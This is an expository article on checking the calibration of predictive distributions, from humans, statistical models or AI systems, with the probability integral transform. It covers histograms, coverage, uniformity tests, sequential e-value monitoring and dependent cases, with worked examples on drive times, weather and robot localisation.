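# Checking the calibration of AI systems' predictive distributions with the probability integral transform

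## Predictive distributions, coverage and the probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) is a way to check whether a forecaster's stated probabilities for unknown numbers agree with the outcomes. The forecaster, who may be a person, a statistical model or an AI system, must give a whole probability distribution for each number instead of one best guess. The PIT value is the share of the forecast's probability that lies at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts were right and the quantities vary continuously, the PIT values from many forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A clear departure from this even spread is evidence that the stated probabilities were wrong.

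### A forecast as a distribution

Suppose someone asks an AI system how many minutes the drive to the airport will take at 8 a.m. tomorrow. "About 50" is a point forecast. It leaves out how much longer the drive might take, which is what someone catching a flight most needs to know. The system can instead give a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible values of an outcome before it is known. In this example, the predictive distribution is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

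The cumulative distribution function (CDF), written F, fully describes the system's forecast of the drive time. F(y) is the forecast probability that the drive takes at most y minutes. In this example, F(50) is 0.5 and F(60) is about 0.84, so the forecast probability of a drive longer than an hour is about 16%. As y grows, F rises from 0 to 1 and never decreases.

The same curve also gives the quantiles. The p-quantile is the smallest y at which F(y) is at least p, a definition that also works for a CDF with jumps or flat stretches. For the drive, the 5% quantile is 33.6 minutes and the 95% quantile is 66.4 minutes. The central 90% prediction interval runs from the first to the second, with 5% of the probability on each side. In general, the central interval at level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

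### What one outcome can show, and what many can

Suppose the drive takes 75 minutes, and the forecast had put the chance of a drive that long at about 0.6%. This casts doubt on the forecast but doesn't disprove it, because a forecaster who stated correct distributions of this kind for a thousand drives would still see about six that ran this long. A single outcome can disprove a forecast only if the forecaster had given it no chance of happening. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, make this point for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the unknown values of a function from a few known ones. The predictive density of such a model is positive on every open interval, so no single value can falsify it.

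The evaluator can't compare the forecast with the correct distribution, because nobody observes that distribution. In the setup that Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) use in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, each occasion has a true distribution G, the forecaster states a distribution F, and the outcome is one random draw from G. The evaluator sees only F and the outcome. Waiting for more outcomes doesn't help, because G may change from one occasion to the next, as Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) point out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*.

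A collection of forecasts can be checked because together they imply frequencies, which can be compared with the outcomes. The simplest check is of coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated prediction intervals. The evaluator compares coverage with the nominal level, the probability that the forecaster attached to the intervals. If a system gives central 90% intervals for 200 unrelated questions, about 180 of the answers should lie inside. The standard deviation of that count is about four, so 176 would be unremarkable, while 140 would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Gaps of that size do occur. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, collected intervals from several language models on rough estimation questions and found that nominal 99% intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time on average. Any single miss could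 be the one in a hundred that a 99% interval allows for, but chance can't explain misses on about a third of the questions.

Coverage has to be measured on outcomes that were not used to fit the forecaster. Pion and Vazquez note that a Gaussian process fitted to exact data puts all its probability on the right value at every point it was fitted to, so coverage on those points is 100% at every nominal level and carries no information. Coverage also depends on how the cases are drawn. A system might have perfect coverage over a year of drives but poor coverage over the Friday evenings in that year, and the yearly figure would not show this.

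Even on the right cases, coverage is a limited summary of calibration. It is measured at one nominal level at a time, so a system with good coverage at 90% may still have poor coverage at 50%. It also doesn't show which side the misses fall on. A system whose 90% intervals miss one drive in ten has correct coverage even if every missed drive took longer than the interval allowed, which is the worse error for someone catching a plane. Diebold and colleagues describe checking every possible interval at once as daunting, and they use the PIT to make the task manageable.

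### The transform and its theorem

The probability integral transform (PIT) value of a forecast with a continuous CDF F is F(Y), where Y is the outcome. An outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at its 90% quantile has a PIT value of 0.9.

The drive to the airport takes 58 minutes, which is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean of 50. A normal distribution has 79% of its probability below that point, so the PIT value is 0.79.

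Suppose we ask the system how many days will pass before the next power cut, and it gives an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 days, so F(y) = 1 − e^(−y/40). If the power fails after 12 days, the PIT value is F(12) = 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 0.26.

A system predicts how many kilograms of apples a tree will bear. It spreads half its probability evenly between 60 and 80 kilograms and the other half evenly between 80 and 140. The tree bears 134 kilograms. The PIT value is the probability the system assigned to yields below 134 kilograms, which includes all of the lower half and 54/60 of the upper half, so it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

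We can compare the values 0.79, 0.26 and 0.95 because each is the outcome's position within its own forecast, whereas errors of 8 minutes and 54 kilograms are in different units. Three values are too few to judge the system, but three hundred could go into a single histogram, and a theorem gives the shape that histogram should have.

The theorem is that if F is continuous and Y really is a draw from F, then F(Y) is uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to fall in any two stretches of equal length between 0 and 1. The proof takes a few lines. Pick any number u strictly between 0 and 1. Because F is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, there is a largest value q at which F(q) = u. Because F never falls, F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at most q. Therefore

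P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = u.

A variable whose chance of being at most u equals u, for every u, is uniform.

The step from P(Y ≤ q) to F(q) is valid only if outcomes follow the forecast distribution, so the result can be used to check the forecast. F must also be continuous. If F jumped from 0.3 to 0.6 at some value, no q would satisfy F(q) = 0.4, and F(Y) could never fall between 0.3 and 0.6. Counts and other discrete outcomes therefore need separate treatment.

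Diebold and colleagues give a formula for the density of the PIT that holds even when the forecast is wrong. If p is the forecast density and f is the true density, the PIT's density at z is f(q)/p(q), where q is the forecast's z-quantile. When the two densities agree, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the PIT is uniform. If the true density around 66.4 minutes, the forecast's 0.95-quantile, were twice what the system had stated, PIT values near 0.95 would occur twice as often as they would under a correct forecast.

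The proof does not depend on the shape of F, so the forecasts can differ from case to case. If each outcome is a draw from its own forecast, each PIT value is uniform, and so is the pooled collection, which gives the uniform benchmark. For a series of forecasts, each made one step ahead with all past outcomes known, Diebold and colleagues prove that the PIT values of correct forecasts are also independent. They write the joint density of the outcomes as a product of conditional densities, each given the past. The change of variables from outcomes to PIT values turns this into a product of ratios f/p, all equal to 1. The independence result does not carry over to longer horizons. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, claims independence only for one-step forecasts and keeps uniformity for longer horizons.

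When F is continuous and strictly increasing, an outcome lies in the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the interval's coverage is the share of PIT values in that band. Other bands give the coverage at other levels. At 80% the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the drive and the power cut were inside their intervals and the apple harvest was not. Coverage does not determine the distribution of PIT values, because coverage of central intervals depends only on how far each value is from 0.5. The system whose misses were all long drives therefore passes the coverage check, even though its PIT values have a gap near 0 and a cluster near 1.

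### Probabilistic calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated distributions and outcomes. It has several precise definitions, and the PIT is used to check the one called probabilistic calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery defined this for a long sequence of forecasts F₁, F₂, … with true distributions G₁, G₂, …. On occasion t, Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) is the true chance that the outcome falls at or below the forecaster's p-quantile. The sequence is probabilistically calibrated if the average of these chances tends to p for every p between 0 and 1.

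The definition only requires errors to cancel on average, so a forecaster can meet it even if the true chance of the outcome falling below the stated median is 70% on one day and 30% on the next.

Later work replaced the sequence with a single joint distribution of forecast and outcome, in which the forecast itself is random because it varies from case to case. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, set this up to treat continuous, discrete and mixed forecasts alike, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, use the same form. They define the PIT as

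Z = F(Y−) + U · (F(Y) − F(Y−)),

where F(Y−) is the forecast probability of a value strictly below the outcome and U is a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, independently of forecast and outcome. A forecast is probabilistically calibrated if Z is uniform. When F is continuous, the two values F(Y−) and F(Y) coincide, the random number drops out, and Z is simply F(Y). When F jumps at the outcome, U picks a point within the jump, and the result is a randomised PIT.

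Resin and colleagues call probabilistic calibration fundamental because it ensures that every prediction interval bounded by the forecast's quantiles has its nominal coverage. This coverage is guaranteed only on average over the collection of forecasts. Resin and colleagues also prove that the converse of the PIT theorem holds when the outcome is continuous and the forecaster issues the same continuous distribution every time. Uniform PIT values then imply that the outcomes follow that distribution. The converse fails once the forecasts vary, and probabilistic calibration is weaker than auto-calibration, which requires that, among cases given the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast.

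### Where the check came from

The PIT predates 1952, although Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013) write that Rosenblatt introduced it that year. Diebold and colleagues write that it dates back "at least" to 1952.

In the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Ronald Fisher explained how to pool the p-values of independent tests by multiplying the logarithm of each by −2, adding the results and looking up the sum in a chi-squared table. *The logic of the Fisher method to combine P-values* (Brainder, 2012) gives the derivation he omitted, which starts from the fact that a p-value is uniform when the hypothesis under test is true. For a continuous test statistic, this is the PIT theorem applied to that statistic. Fisher relied on this result without stating it. The transform had its name by 1938, when *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit* (Pearson,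 1938) discussed tests that Fisher, Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman had built on it. According to *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting* (2021), Paul Lévy based his theory of denumerable probabilities on the uniformity of the transform in a 1937 book.

In *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952), Rosenblatt extended the transform to several variables. The first variable is transformed by its own CDF, the second by its CDF given the first, and so on, and the resulting values are independent and uniform. Rosenblatt cites Lévy for related transformations and proposes testing a hypothesised distribution by checking the transformed values for uniformity. Diebold and colleagues' theorem for sequential forecasts has the same structure, with each outcome conditioned on those before it.

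Earlier work used the transform to test whether a sample came from a given distribution. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery credit two papers with using it to judge forecasters, Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and a later one by Diebold, Gunther and Tay. Under Dawid's prequential principle, an evaluator should assess forecasts only on the pairs of forecast and outcome. This suits AI systems because the evaluator does not need to know how the system arrived at its distribution. Diebold and colleagues brought the method to economics, applying it to simulated data and then to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery separated probabilistic calibration from other kinds and insisted that evaluators also look at sharpness, meaning how concentrated the predictive distributions are. They tested their approach on wind speed forecasts at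 a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest.

Machine learning took up calibration later, mostly through classification, where a forecast assigns probabilities to classes with no natural order, so a CDF has little meaning. Resin and colleagues name a 2017 study by Guo and co-authors as one of the studies that brought calibration to a wide audience in that field, and a 2023 study by Dheur and Ben Taieb as its counterpart for numerical outcomes. In 2018, Kuleshov and co-authors proposed correcting miscalibrated numerical forecasts by using held-out data to learn an increasing function that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies.

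### The forms in which AI systems state distributions

The theory assumes that the forecaster reports the full predictive distribution F, but AI systems often report less. The table lists five ways of answering the airport question, all roughly consistent with the normal distribution used above, and shows what an evaluator can work out from each after a drive of 58 minutes.

| Form of the forecast | Example | What follows for F(58) |
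|---|---|---|
| Formula with parameters | Normal, mean 50, standard deviation 10 | 0.79, to any precision |
| Probabilities over bins | Under 40 minutes: 16%; 40 to 50: 34%; 50 to 60: 34%; over 60: 16% | Between 0.50 and 0.84 |
| A few quantiles | 5%: 34; 25%: 43; 50%: 50; 75%: 57; 95%: 66 | Between 0.75 and 0.95 |
| Samples | 37, 42, 45, 47, 49, 51, 54, 56, 59, 66 | 8 of 10 samples lie at or below 58 |
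| A single interval | 90% central interval from 34 to 66 | Between 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the formula gives an exact F(Y) for every outcome. Bins and quantiles specify F at only a few points, so unless the outcome lands on one of them, the evaluator has a range of possible values for F(Y), called a PIT interval. For the single interval, this range is so wide that it shows little more than whether the outcome fell inside the forecast interval. That is enough to measure coverage, as Epstein and colleagues did. Conformal prediction, a popular method that can be applied to any model and guarantees coverage on average, has the same limitation in its standard form because, as Pion and Vazquez note, it gives intervals at fixed levels rather than a full distribution. An extension of the method does provide a full distribution.

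Samples are the least obvious case. An evaluator can treat the ten numbers as a distribution with a tenth of the probability on each, and then F(58) is exactly 0.8. But the CDF is then a step function, so the theorem's assumption of continuity fails. If the samples only stand in for a smooth distribution inside the system, 0.8 is an estimate of that distribution's CDF at 58, which the system has not reported. Resin and colleagues stress how common this form is. It includes the ensembles used in weather forecasting (sets of simulations run side by side), many Bayesian models and modern generative neural networks.

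An evaluator can always fill the gaps by assumption. For example, spreading the probability evenly within each bin in the table gives F(58) = 0.50 + 0.34 × 0.8, or about 0.77, close to the 0.79 from the formula. But the bin above 60 minutes has no upper limit, so the evaluator would have to choose one before spreading its probability evenly, and the PIT values near 1 would then depend on a number the system never supplied.

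## From PIT values to a verdict: histograms and tests of uniformity

An evaluator with a few hundred PIT values usually starts by plotting them in a histogram. Calibrated forecasts give bars of roughly equal height, and the most common errors each produce a recognisable shape. Suppose every outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The table gives the long-run share of PIT values in each fifth of the range from 0 to 1, for a correct forecast and three wrong ones.

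| Forecast | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: N(0, 1) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Too narrow: N(0, 0.5²) | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% | 59% |
| Too wide: N(0, 2²) | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Too low: N(−0.5, 1) | 9% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 37% | 86% |

The forecaster who states N(0, 0.5²) is overconfident. The 5% quantile of that forecast is −1.645 × 0.5, or about −0.82. Standard normal outcomes fall below −0.82 about 21% of the time, so about 21% of the PIT values lie below 0.05, compared with 5% for a calibrated forecaster. By symmetry, another 21% lie above 0.95. The nominal 90% interval, from −0.82 to 0.82, therefore contains only about 59% of outcomes. The histogram is U-shaped and steepest at the edges. The density formula of Diebold and colleagues gives its height relative to the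 uniform as 0.5 at a PIT value of 0.5 and 3.8 at a PIT value of 0.01.

A forecaster who states N(0, 2²) is too cautious. Outcomes rarely reach the tails of such a wide distribution, so the PIT values gather around 0.5 and the histogram has a hump. Bias makes the histogram slope. When the forecasts are too low, outcomes keep landing in the upper halves of the forecast distributions, so the bars get taller towards the PIT = 1 end. If an AI system's forecasts of the drive time to the airport produced this histogram, the drives would be taking longer than it had predicted.

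The histogram's shape doesn't always identify the cause. A forecaster may state the right standard deviation but place the mean one standard deviation too high in half the cases and one too low in the rest. The histogram is again a U, with about 13% of the PIT values below 0.05 and 13% above 0.95. Widening the forecasts would flatten it, but correcting the means would be better. Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues give cases that are even harder to diagnose by eye in *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis*, including outcomes that clustered around two values when the forecasts had a single peak, and skewed outcomes paired with symmetric forecasts. They trained a neural network on synthetic histograms to infer the distribution of the outcomes relative to the forecast from the histogram's shape.

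### Coverage at every level from the folded PIT

The folded PIT of an outcome with PIT value u is v = |2u − 1|, twice the distance from u to 0.5. It is 0 for an outcome at the forecast's median and close to 1 for an outcome far out in either tail.

For a continuous, strictly increasing CDF, the outcome lies in the central interval at level λ exactly when its PIT value u is between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2. Doubling u and subtracting 1 turns this condition into −λ ≤ 2u − 1 ≤ λ, which is the same as v ≤ λ. The folded PIT v is therefore the level of the smallest central interval that contains the outcome. The 58-minute drive had a PIT value of 0.79, so v is 0.58, and every central interval at a level of 58% or more contains the outcome.

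The observed coverage at level λ is then the share of cases with v ≤ λ, so a plot of observed against nominal coverage for all central intervals is the empirical CDF of the folded PIT values. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, builds a family of tests on this identity. If u is uniform, v is too, so a calibrated forecaster's coverage curve follows the diagonal apart from chance variation. For the overconfident forecaster in the table, the curve lies below the diagonal. Coverage is 0.59 at λ = 0.9, and the largest shortfall is near λ = 0.83, where coverage is about 0.5.

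Folding discards which side of the median each outcome fell on, so PIT values of 0.21 and 0.79 both become 0.58. Podsztavek and colleagues point out that the PIT histogram and the calibration plot common in machine learning display the same distribution, one as a density and the other as a CDF. This is exact when the plot shows how often outcomes fall below each stated quantile, and such a plot keeps the information that folding discards. A plot of how often outcomes fall inside central intervals displays the folded PIT.

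Pion and Vazquez prove that the average coverage error over all levels is at most twice the largest gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal. The factor is two because an interval has two ends, and the CDF can be off by the largest gap at each. For the overconfident forecaster, the largest gap is about 0.16 in the raw PIT and 0.32 in the folded PIT, so folding makes an error in spread easier to detect.

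### Tests on a fixed set of cases

Even a calibrated forecaster's histogram is uneven, so the evaluator needs to know how much unevenness chance would produce. A test is a rule for rejecting the hypothesis of calibration, chosen so that a calibrated forecaster fails with only a small probability, called the level of the test and usually set at 5%.

The simplest test uses one nominal coverage level. If N independent outcomes each have probability λ of falling inside their intervals, the number inside follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and λ. For 100 central 90% intervals, a two-sided test at the 5% level accepts any count from 84 to 95. The overconfident forecaster in the table would typically have about 59 outcomes inside its intervals.

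Testing coverage at a single level is a narrow check, but testing at more levels raises the chance of a false alarm. Valentin calculates that if ten tests at 5% each were independent, a calibrated forecaster would fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests on the same cases are positively correlated, which lowers this figure, but it stays well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction restores the intended level by running each of the ten tests at 0.5%. This widens the accepted range for the 90% intervals to between 81 and 97, but it also makes a moderately overconfident forecaster more likely to pass.

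Pearson's chi-square test compares the observed and expected counts in the histogram. For each bin, it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. With 100 cases and the five bins in the table, the overconfident forecaster's long-run shares give a total of about 31, far above the 5% critical value of 9.5. However, the test ignores the order of the bins, so a steady slope gives the same total as the same bar heights in a random order. The result also depends on the number of bins.

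Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyses that choice. Binning can only hide miscalibration, because an excess and a shortage inside the same bin cancel. Kipnis's example is a PIT density that oscillates between 0.8 and 1.2 through 50 complete cycles. A histogram with 50 bins has one full cycle in each and is flat. Very narrow bins have the opposite problem, since each one contains few cases and chance variation swamps the pattern. Kipnis measures the size of the miscalibration, ε, by the area between the density of the PIT and the uniform density. For n cases in N bins, the strength of the evidence relative to chance variation is about nε²/√(2N) when the miscalibration is small. If R is the largest acceptable sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities, the finest usable binning is

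N = n²ε⁴ / (8[Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²),

rounded down, where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For the oscillating density, ε is about 0.127. With 5,000 cases and R = 0.1, the formula allows 303 bins. With 365 cases, a year of daily forecasts, it allows only one, so no histogram of that year could guarantee detection of an error this small. The guarantee assumes a suitable statistic. Kipnis's is close to chi-square but subtracts each bin's count from its squared deviation, which stabilises the variance when most bins are nearly empty.

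A histogram with limits around each bar also has the multiple-testing problem. In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) plot the same 250 values with 20 bins and again with 50, showing 95% limits for each bin. All the bars stay inside the limits with 20 bins, but some cross them with 50. With 50 bins, chance alone would produce about two or three crossings.

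The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest vertical gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal, so it needs no bins. For calibrated continuous forecasts, the distribution of this gap depends only on the number of cases, not on the shapes of the forecasts. Valentin uses the approximate critical value √(ln(2/α)/(2N)) at level α. At the 5% level, this is 0.136 for 100 cases and 0.071 for 365. Applying the same test to the folded PIT checks the coverage curve at every level at once. Valentin reports that this test has more power than the Bonferroni method when outcomes spread 10% more widely than forecast. Coverage at 80% and coverage at 85% depend on almost the same cases. The KS test accounts for this overlap, while the Bonferroni method allows for the worst possible dependence between the separate tests.

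The KS test is weak in the tails. The empirical CDF varies most near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 and 1, yet the test allows the same gap from the uniform CDF everywhere. With 365 cases, the limit of 0.071 is about 2.7 standard deviations at the centre and more than 13 at a PIT value of 0.01. Suppose 18 outcomes fell below the forecast's 1% quantile, where a calibrated forecaster would expect three or four. The chance of so many is below one in a million, but the gap is only 0.04, so this excess alone would not make the KS test reject calibration.

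Säilynoja and colleagues draw a band whose width matches how much the empirical CDF varies at each point. If the forecaster is calibrated, the number of PIT values at or below any point z is binomial with parameters N and z, so binomial quantiles give limits for the empirical CDF there. Setting 95% limits at each point separately would make the band too narrow for the curve as a whole. They therefore simulate many uniform samples of the same size, find the point in each where the curve is most extreme under the binomial distribution, and record how improbable that extreme is. The 5% quantile of these probabilities sets the limits at every point, so that about 95% of calibrated forecasters produce a curve that stays entirely inside the band. They also give a faster exact calculation, which cuts the time for 250 values from ten seconds to 0.6.

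The band is narrow when there are many cases, so the recommended plot shows the difference from the diagonal. For forecasts that are too low, the difference dips below zero in a single trough. For forecasts that are too narrow, it climbs steeply at both ends and falls through the middle. The sample that passed with 20 bins and failed with 50 stays inside the band.

### Rejecting only overconfidence, and tolerating small errors

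A robot that underestimates its uncertainty about the position of a cliff edge may drive over it, whereas overestimating that uncertainty only wastes some time. Valentin therefore proposes tests that reject only when intervals are too narrow, so an overcautious forecaster passes however wide its intervals are. For a single coverage level, the evaluator rejects only if too few outcomes fall inside the intervals. The test for all levels together uses the largest amount by which the coverage curve falls below the diagonal, with a critical value of √(ln(1/α)/(2N)). At the 5% level, this is 0.122 for 100 cases and 0.064 for 365.

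The one-sided folded test rarely detects small biases but can detect large ones, although Valentin describes it as effectively blind to bias. If the outcomes average a quarter of a standard deviation above the forecast mean, coverage of the 90% intervals falls only to 89%. A bias of a full standard deviation reduces it to 74%, and the coverage curve then falls up to 0.21 below the diagonal, which is enough for the test to reject at either sample size. A safety test should reject such forecasts, because misplaced intervals can miss as many outcomes as intervals that are too narrow.

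No forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so with enough cases any test will detect errors too small to matter. In Valentin's example, the outcomes have a standard deviation 1 + ε times the stated one, and the test statistic grows like ε√(2n). An error of 3% reaches the usual 5% threshold at about 2,100 cases, and an error of 0.1% at about 1.9 million. Valentin proposes a tolerance margin, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. The evaluator rejects calibration only if coverage at some level falls short of nominal by more than the margin plus the critical value.

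Valentin presents this as a form of equivalence testing, a method from biostatistics for showing that two treatments differ by less than a stated margin. But the usual equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small, whereas Valentin's rule accepts a forecaster unless there is evidence that the error is large. A small sample therefore makes passing easy. With 20 cases and a margin of 0.02, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contained only 61% of the outcomes could still pass. To show that coverage is adequate, an evaluator would have to require it to be acceptable across the whole range of sampling error.

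Valentin applied several of these tests to 365 daily forecasts of the maximum temperature at one weather station in 2016. The forecasting model used the previous 30 days to produce a normal distribution for the next day's maximum, with an average standard deviation of 3.2°C. The verdicts at the 5% level were as follows:

| Test | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial tests at 18 coverage levels, with Bonferroni | Reject | Pass |
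| One-sided KS test on the folded PIT | Pass | Pass |
| KS test on the raw PIT | Reject | Reject |

The KS test on the raw PIT gave a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a calibrated forecaster would produce a gap at least this large between the empirical CDF and the diagonal about once in a thousand such years. The empirical CDF lay on one side of the diagonal. Valentin attributes this to a small bias in the forecast mean, but the average forecast matched the average temperature to a tenth of a degree. With a standard deviation of 3.2°C, a bias of that size would move the curve by only about 0.01, while a p-value of 0.001 requires a gap of about 0.10. Skewed errors are a more likely explanation. If many days were slightly warmer than forecast and a few were much colder, the mean error could be near zero while most PIT values were above 0.5.

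Valentin reads the pass on the folded PIT as evidence that the intervals were wide enough for safe use. The binomial tests are evidence against this, because coverage fell below their limits at several high levels. These levels matter most for safety, and the KS test is least sensitive there. With 365 cases and no tolerance, it would pass a forecaster whose 95% intervals covered only 89% of outcomes and so missed more than twice as often as stated. The rejections disappear with a tolerance of 0.02, so the shortfall was probably modest. Still, an evaluator who cares about rare, large errors should test the high levels separately or use a band that narrows towards the ends.

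### Monitoring forecasts as they arrive

All these tests assume that the number of cases was fixed in advance. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every new outcome and stops at the first rejection will reject a calibrated forecaster far more than 5% of the time. Waiting until a planned end date avoids this, but it leaves a faulty system in use until then.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative quantity, calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It can be read as the amount a gambler has after starting with one unit and betting against the forecaster at odds that would be fair if the forecasts were calibrated. A large e-value is therefore evidence of miscalibration.

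Suppose a gambler bets that a system's 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. Each outcome inside its interval multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If true coverage is 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. Against the forecaster with 59% coverage, the capital typically grows by about 24% per case and passes 20 times its starting value after about 14 cases.

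The stopping guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. An evaluator can therefore check after every outcome, raise an alarm as soon as the capital reaches 20, and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The gambler may change the bet along the way but must fix each one before seeing the outcome. A poor bet doesn't invalidate the guarantee, though it can delay or prevent detection.

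A bet on one coverage level leaves most of the PIT distribution untested. Arnold and colleagues bet on the whole distribution by fitting a density to the PIT values so far and multiplying the capital by the height of that density at the next PIT value. The area under a density is 1, so the expected multiplier for a uniform PIT value is 1 and the bet is fair. Beta densities work well because they can be sloped, humped or U-shaped, and kernel density estimates can follow more complicated patterns.

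In simulations with 360 cases, the KS test detected bias more often than these e-values did, but it detected errors in spread less often. The comparison assumes that the evaluator stops when the capital first reaches 20. An evaluator who looks only at the final capital will detect fewer faulty forecasters, because the capital can reach 20 and then fall back below it.

The 24-hour wind forecasts for Schwerin, one of 22 German weather stations in the study, had a nearly flat PIT histogram over the whole period from 2009 to early 2014, but they were biased. The bias ran in one direction until the end of 2011 and then reversed, so the two errors cancelled in the histogram. A gambler betting against the forecasts had a capital of more than ten million at the end of 2011, then lost nearly all of it by continuing to bet on the old bias. At Helgoland, the capital from bets against the temperature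 forecasts rose mainly in the first half of each year. Separate density estimates confirmed that the bias was confined to January to June, a pattern the forecasting method's own division of the year had missed.

Valentin also ran a monitor of this kind on the temperature forecasts, betting against the 90% intervals. Its capital crossed 20 between day 100 and day 150 and then fell back. The alarm still stands after the fall, because the guarantee covers the first crossing. The alarm is also consistent with the one-sided test on the full year, because the monitor tests the hypothesis that each interval has a 90% chance of containing the temperature given everything that has already happened. A forecaster who is overconfident in spring and overcautious in autumn violates this hypothesis even if average coverage for the year is correct.

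In Valentin's other trial, a simulated robot estimated its position from noisy distances to beacons. The software represented its uncertainty by a cloud of 500 possible positions but didn't account for the robot's slight drift. At each step the monitor chose a random direction, measured positions along it and checked whether the true position lay in the central 90% of the cloud. Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three drift speeds. The monitor raised no alarms at half the baseline drift. It raised alarms in three runs at the baseline, typically around step 330, and in nine runs at double the baseline, typically around step 143. Even at the fastest drift, it missed the error in 11 of the 20 runs.

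### When the cases are not independent

The critical values for the binomial, chi-square and KS tests assume that the cases are independent. A calibrated forecaster can produce uniform PIT values that are strongly dependent, and the tests then have the wrong error rate.

Suppose an AI system gives central 90% intervals for 200 questions. If the questions are unrelated, the number of outcomes that fall inside their intervals has a standard deviation of about four. But if the questions come in 20 groups of ten that each depend on one oil price or one election, a single surprise produces several misses together. With a correlation of 0.3 between successes in the same group, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and a nominal 5% test rejects a calibrated system about 31% of the time. The evaluator can correct for this by keeping one question from each group or by resampling whole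 groups to estimate the variation.

Overlapping forecast horizons have a similar effect. A weather service that forecasts the weather three days ahead every day has already issued its forecasts for Thursday, Friday and Saturday by Wednesday afternoon. An unexpected cold front that forms that evening can make all three less accurate. More generally, PIT values for forecasts made h steps ahead may be dependent when they are less than h steps apart, even if every forecast is calibrated. An evaluator could keep only every h-th forecast, but this would discard most of the data.

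Arnold and colleagues use all the forecasts by splitting them into h interleaved series. For three-day forecasts, one series contains days 1, 4, 7 and so on, another days 2, 5, 8, and the last days 3, 6, 9. The gambler reinvests winnings within each series, and the average capital across the h series is a valid e-value for any number of cases fixed in advance. Detection is slower because each series has only a third of the cases. A correction is also needed if the evaluator checks the average after every outcome and can stop at any time, because recent weather already carries information about pending outcomes, and the timing of the stop could exploit it. A safe rule is to average the highest capital each series has reached so far and multiply the alarm threshold by e × ln(h), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For three-day forecasts and a 5% level, the threshold rises from 20 to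 about 60.

The e-value monitor's stopping guarantee doesn't apply to the robot trial, because misses at neighbouring steps are dependent. Valentin notes that these steps share most of the same information, but argues that the monitor remains valid because it needs only a 90% chance of success at each step given the past. However, the robot's software never receives the true position, while the monitor does. After a miss, the software is likely to be wrong in the same direction at the next step, even if its model of the world is perfect, so the chance of success given the past is below 90%. The guarantee is safer for daily temperatures, because the forecaster knows each day's outcome before issuing the next forecast.

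### Outcomes the forecaster has already seen

Tests on PIT values, like coverage checks, need outcomes that were not used to fit the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster knows that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 but must estimate their mean from five of them. With no prior information about the mean, the predictive distribution for a sixth measurement is normal, centred on the average of the five, with variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. If the evaluator checks this distribution against the same five measurements, their deviations from the average have variance 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, because each measurement pulled the average towards itself. The PIT values cluster around 0.5, and the 90% intervals cover about 96% of the measurements. The forecaster therefore looks underconfident, which would hide real overconfidence of a similar size.

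The cleanest solution is to check the model against new outcomes. When data are scarce, statisticians often use leave-one-out PIT instead, which forecasts each case with a model fitted to all the others. In the example, the forecast for one measurement is centred on the average of the other four and has variance 1.25. The measurement's deviation from that average also has variance 1.25, so each PIT value is exactly uniform.

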